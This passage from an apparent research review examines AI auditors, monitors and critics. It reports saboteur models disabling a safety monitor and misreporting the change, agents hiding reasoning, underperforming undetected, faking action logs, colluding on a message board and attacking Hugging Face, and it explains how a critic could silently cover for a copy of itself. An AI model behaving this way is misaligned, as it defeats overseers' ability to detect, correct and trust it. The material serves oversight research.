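| A helper model that gets the target to write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
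| A helper model that supplies the first words of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of test conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Replies from the target with its internal activity pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work without access to the model's internals, but they rely on the helper for inputs. When the investigator had to think up the inputs itself, these tools did no better than chat alone.

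Access to internal activity had mixed results. With the weaker training against confession, it raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and left it at about 34% on models trained on demonstrations. With the stronger training, it lowered the success rate by three or four percentage points on both kinds of model. Pushing a model towards honesty was the worst tool, because the model often admitted to faults it didn't have and the investigator then looked for them.

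The winning tool, which asks the target to continue a text, also did well largely because of how the researchers planted the behaviours. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents, but the overall rate of 58.0% implies a rate of only about 31% on the models trained on demonstrations. A model that has learned its fault from documents will naturally write similar text when given the start of such a document. On the hardest group, which was trained on demonstrations and penalised for confessing, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

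Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which group best resembles a future model that develops a fault on its own. They also point out that training on one narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of a network, so a fault that developed gradually in ordinary training might be harder to find than the faults in any of these groups.

The investigator often had the evidence but didn't understand it. In one test, the model faked solutions to programming problems, and a tool for reading its internal activity picked out features related to the input and output formats of programming contests. The investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the fault. When the model was biased against AI regulation, the same tool picked out features about AI governance, and the investigator's success rose from one run in 16 to eight in 16. The tool provided a clue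 in both cases, but the investigator still had to think of the right explanation.

The benchmark measures recall but provides little information about precision. Every model had a planted fault, so the investigator never had to decide whether a fault existed. A run could also count as successful even if it contained nine false accusations.

### Saboteurs among innocent models

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, did include innocent models. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and compared them with two benign versions. They did not train the saboteurs to conceal what they did, so the test was easier than AuditBench in that respect.

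One saboteur was asked to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory and crashing. The saboteur edited the monitor so that its lists of warning signs were empty, then reported that it had simplified the detector and fixed the problem. An overseer who read only the report, or checked only that the program ran, would have approved the change. A critic that opened the edited file could show the overseer the empty lists.

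An automated auditor tested all five models in about 2,100 conversations. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to review the results. He identified all five models correctly and was more than 97% confident about each of the three saboteurs. The automated auditor's own report and scores pointed to only one of them.

For the other two, the automated auditor almost always recorded the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations but left it out of its summary. The average scores hardly moved because even the benign models misbehaved in minor ways. For example, if 21 of 2,100 conversations score 9 out of 10 for suspicion and the rest score 3, the average is only 0.06 higher than if they all scored 3. The researcher succeeded by reading the highest-scoring conversations, which suggests that a critic should give the overseer its worst finding rather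 than an average.

### Actions alone, or the reasoning too

An auditor examines a model before anyone relies on it, while a monitor watches an agent as it works. Some monitors see only the agent's actions, and others also see its written reasoning, often called its chain of thought. Agents can state their intent to misbehave openly in this reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" as examples, and cites Baker and colleagues (2025) for the view that reading the reasoning catches more misbehaviour than watching actions alone.

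In *Can Reasoning Models Obfuscate Reasoning?* (2025), monitors that read an agent's reasoning detected about 96–98% of malicious behaviour when the agent wasn't trying to hide it, while monitors that saw only actions detected 8–20%. But training an agent against a monitor that reads its reasoning can make that reasoning less informative.

*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) examined 33 pieces of work in which AI research agents had cheated and got past a panel of three reviewers. When the same panel received the full record of each agent's work, including every reasoning step, command and output, it caught 21 of the 33. In many of these cases, the agent had written that it could read the answers to the test, but the finished code hid that it had used them.

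The panel still passed 12, which looked like legitimate mathematics or modelling even in the agent's reasoning. Three of those 12 belong to a disputed group. Excluding that group, it passed nine of 30. These cases matter most for a critic with wide access because no log contained an admission, so the critic would have had to work out for itself that the method was a cheat.

The panel made its extra detections without raising false alarms. It flagged two of 40 supposedly honest records, and an independent review found that both agents had cheated. The other 38 produced no false alarms, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 9%, which would matter a great deal where cheating is rare.

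*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that seeing an agent's reasoning helped when it mentioned a secret task that the agent's actions did not reveal. The main tests nevertheless used monitors that see only actions, since the reasoning may be unavailable and may not reflect what the agent is really doing. The paper treats reasoning as a useful supplement when it can be trusted.

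A more capable monitor helps little if the evidence is missing, which is a milder form of the problem in the query model. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) studied models whose training had rewarded something other than what their instructions asked for. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna as the monitor improved two measures of detection by only 0.09 and 0.12, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On one task, where the fault was a bias related to models' identities, the newer monitor caught no more cases than the old one because the reasoning rarely mentioned the bias.

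### OpenAI's position in September 2026

The most recent evidence from a leading developer is not encouraging for critics that depend on written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to put incriminating information there. The model's technical documentation, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

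When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes escaped notice when asked to carry out sabotage. OpenAI stresses that it had instructed the model to evade monitoring in most of these cases. It found no sign of secret messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and infers that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

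OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol, partly because Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in monitoring of more than 54,000 simulated internal coding tasks. By itself, the lower count could mean either that Astra behaves better or that its misbehaviour is harder to detect. If a monitor catches 80% of one model's bad actions and 40% of another's, and the two models misbehave equally often, the second will receive half as many flags. OpenAI has other evidence for its view, including a new set of alignment tests.

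The company has kept its monitors and extended them to all outside use in which Astra operates tools. It also concludes that the results make it important to develop audits that go beyond reading models' reasoning. No obvious replacement is ready, given how unevenly the tools in AuditBench performed.

### A critic that reviews real code

OpenAI has also used a critic for ordinary programming. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes a reviewer for pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague would normally check. It can open the whole codebase and run code, whereas CriticGPT, OpenAI's earlier critic, read short programs.

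GPT-5 found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could open the codebase and run code than when it read only the changed lines. Making a critic report more or fewer problems usually reduces either missed problems or false alarms while increasing the other, whereas the extra information reduced both.

By October 2025, the reviewer was checking more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day, as well as every pull request inside OpenAI. Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 46% of those comments led to a code change, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written code.

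Trębacz and colleagues deliberately gave up some recall, because programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. If p is the chance that a comment is correct, they want comments for which this is as large as possible:

(p × cost saved) − cost of checking − ((1 − p) × cost of a false alarm).

A comment is worth making when the total is above zero, which happens when p exceeds

(cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm).

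Suppose a typical bug does 60 minutes' worth of damage, a false alarm does 10 minutes' worth, and a check takes 5 minutes. The reviewer should report a suspected bug when it is at least 21% likely to be real. For a deliberate back door that would do 6,000 minutes' worth of damage, the threshold falls to 0.25%. A reviewer tuned to typical bugs will therefore not report many suspicions that would be worth checking if the agent might be hostile. OpenAI uses more sensitive checks when it trains its coding models, where false alarms matter less.

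None of these figures shows how many flaws the reviewer misses, because a flaw it doesn't report produces no comment for an author to accept or reject. OpenAI did measure recall, but only on problems that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed. If there were 100 flaws and the earlier reviewer had found 60, a new reviewer that found 54 of those 60 would score 90%, even if it found none of the other 40 and its true recall was 54%. Well-hidden flaws are especially likely to be among those the earlier reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that the test covers only problems people already know about. They also report that fewer accepted changes later needed a bug fix, which is better evidence that the reviewer catches real problems, though a back door that nobody has noticed wouldn't prompt a fix either.

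#### Approving actions before they happen

Two of the code reviewer's designers later worked with others on a critic that can block actions. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a separate agent that decides whether Codex may act outside its sandbox, the restricted area in which it normally works. Like the code reviewer, this agent isn't trying to finish the task it checks, but it is not a new version of that reviewer.

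In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and never reached the reviewing agent. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. In tests with artificial cases, it refused 90.3% of overeager actions, such as deleting data that nobody had asked Codex to delete, and 99.3% of attacks that planted instructions in material Codex was reading.

The designers say this does not protect against a scheming agent. Such an agent could make a harmful request look harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox. The critic's limited access is again the weak point, because it sees less than a tenth of the agent's actions.

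### Why a critic might stay silent

A critic could also find a flaw and choose not to report it. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), a monitor must not collude with the agent, and it also needs enough ability and some resistance to being misled by the agent's rationalisations.

Zero-sum rewards should remove the critic's motive to stay silent. Suppose the agent earns the overseer's score out of 10 and the critic earns 10 minus that score. The agent submits a copied picture that would get 9 points if nobody objected and 2 if the overseer saw the source. The critic earns 1 point if it stays silent and 8 if it reveals the source. The agent can't offer the critic a share of its gains, because their rewards always add up to 10.

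A small change to the rewards can undo this. If the overseer also gives both of them 8 points whenever a picture passes without a complaint, perhaps to encourage quick work, the silent critic gets 9 points and the honest one still gets 8. A critic that receives the same reward whatever it reports has no reason to look for the source at all.

Another attraction of zero-sum reward is that it penalises silence even about flaws the trainer doesn't know exist, because a critic with checkable evidence always lowers the score by producing it. A critic trained only on planted flaws has no such incentive to report a new kind of flaw.

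A reward can change a critic's behaviour only if the critic sometimes does what is rewarded. If a critic reports a certain kind of flaw once in 100 opportunities, training will reinforce those reports and make them more common, but if it never reports that kind of flaw, there is nothing to reinforce. Zero-sum reward therefore gives good protection against a critic that acts to get reward, and much less against one that consistently acts to protect the agent.

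Such a critic is easiest to imagine when it and the agent are the same model, as OpenAI's code reviewer and code generator are. A copy shares the agent's knowledge and any lasting aim that training gave it. The two might not need to communicate. If the agent marked a back door with a particular odd variable name, the critic could recognise the mark because it would choose the same name, and each could predict that the other would say nothing.

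An overseer would struggle to distinguish this from a shared blind spot, which produces the same silence without intent. Trębacz and colleagues watch for a coding model learning to avoid its own checks, but they cannot measure this directly. They compare how often the reviewer finds worthwhile problems in Codex's code and in people's, and so far it remains similarly effective on both. A drop in the rate for Codex could mean either that Codex was writing better code or that the reviewer could no longer detect its flaws. Planted flaws would help, because the overseer could check whether a critic reports the same flaw less often when the code appears to come from a copy of itself.

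Models sometimes give false reports when they are supposed to be checking other models. In the audit by Treutlein and colleagues, one of the two benign models gave a clearly false and misleading report while acting as a monitor. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies of models from several developers, and the behavior they described included falsifying labels for AI monitoring. Both examples make it unsafe to assume that a critic's silence is sincere, though neither is evidence of an agreement between a critic and an agent.

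#### Agents that helped one another

The clearest evidence that agents will cooperate against an overseer came by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on computer-security tasks, some of which turned out to be impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 agents set up a message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Much of the traffic was about how to trick the program that scored their work. About 700 of the agents later attacked the company Hugging Face, mainly to learn how that program worked.

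The agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but they joined because they expected the research to be useful to all of them and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some also learned to fake the record of their own actions, so that one command appeared in the log while another ran. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all of them small tests, and its AI classifiers missed several cases that the investigators knew about. A critic that relies on an agent's log needs a log that the agent can't write to. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by one of the investigators, adds that the agents seldom seemed to want to deceive people and were instead targeting the automated scorer.

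None of these agents earned reward by opposing another. They were all looking for a way to get a passing score on an impossible task, so the incident doesn't show whether zero-sum rewards would have set them against each other. Their behavior does bear on that question, because zero-sum reward works only on agents that put their own score first, and these agents repeatedly ran experiments that risked failing their own task to get information for the group. They may have risked less than it seems, since the recruiters sought out agents with little of their budget left and told at least one that it had no score left to lose.
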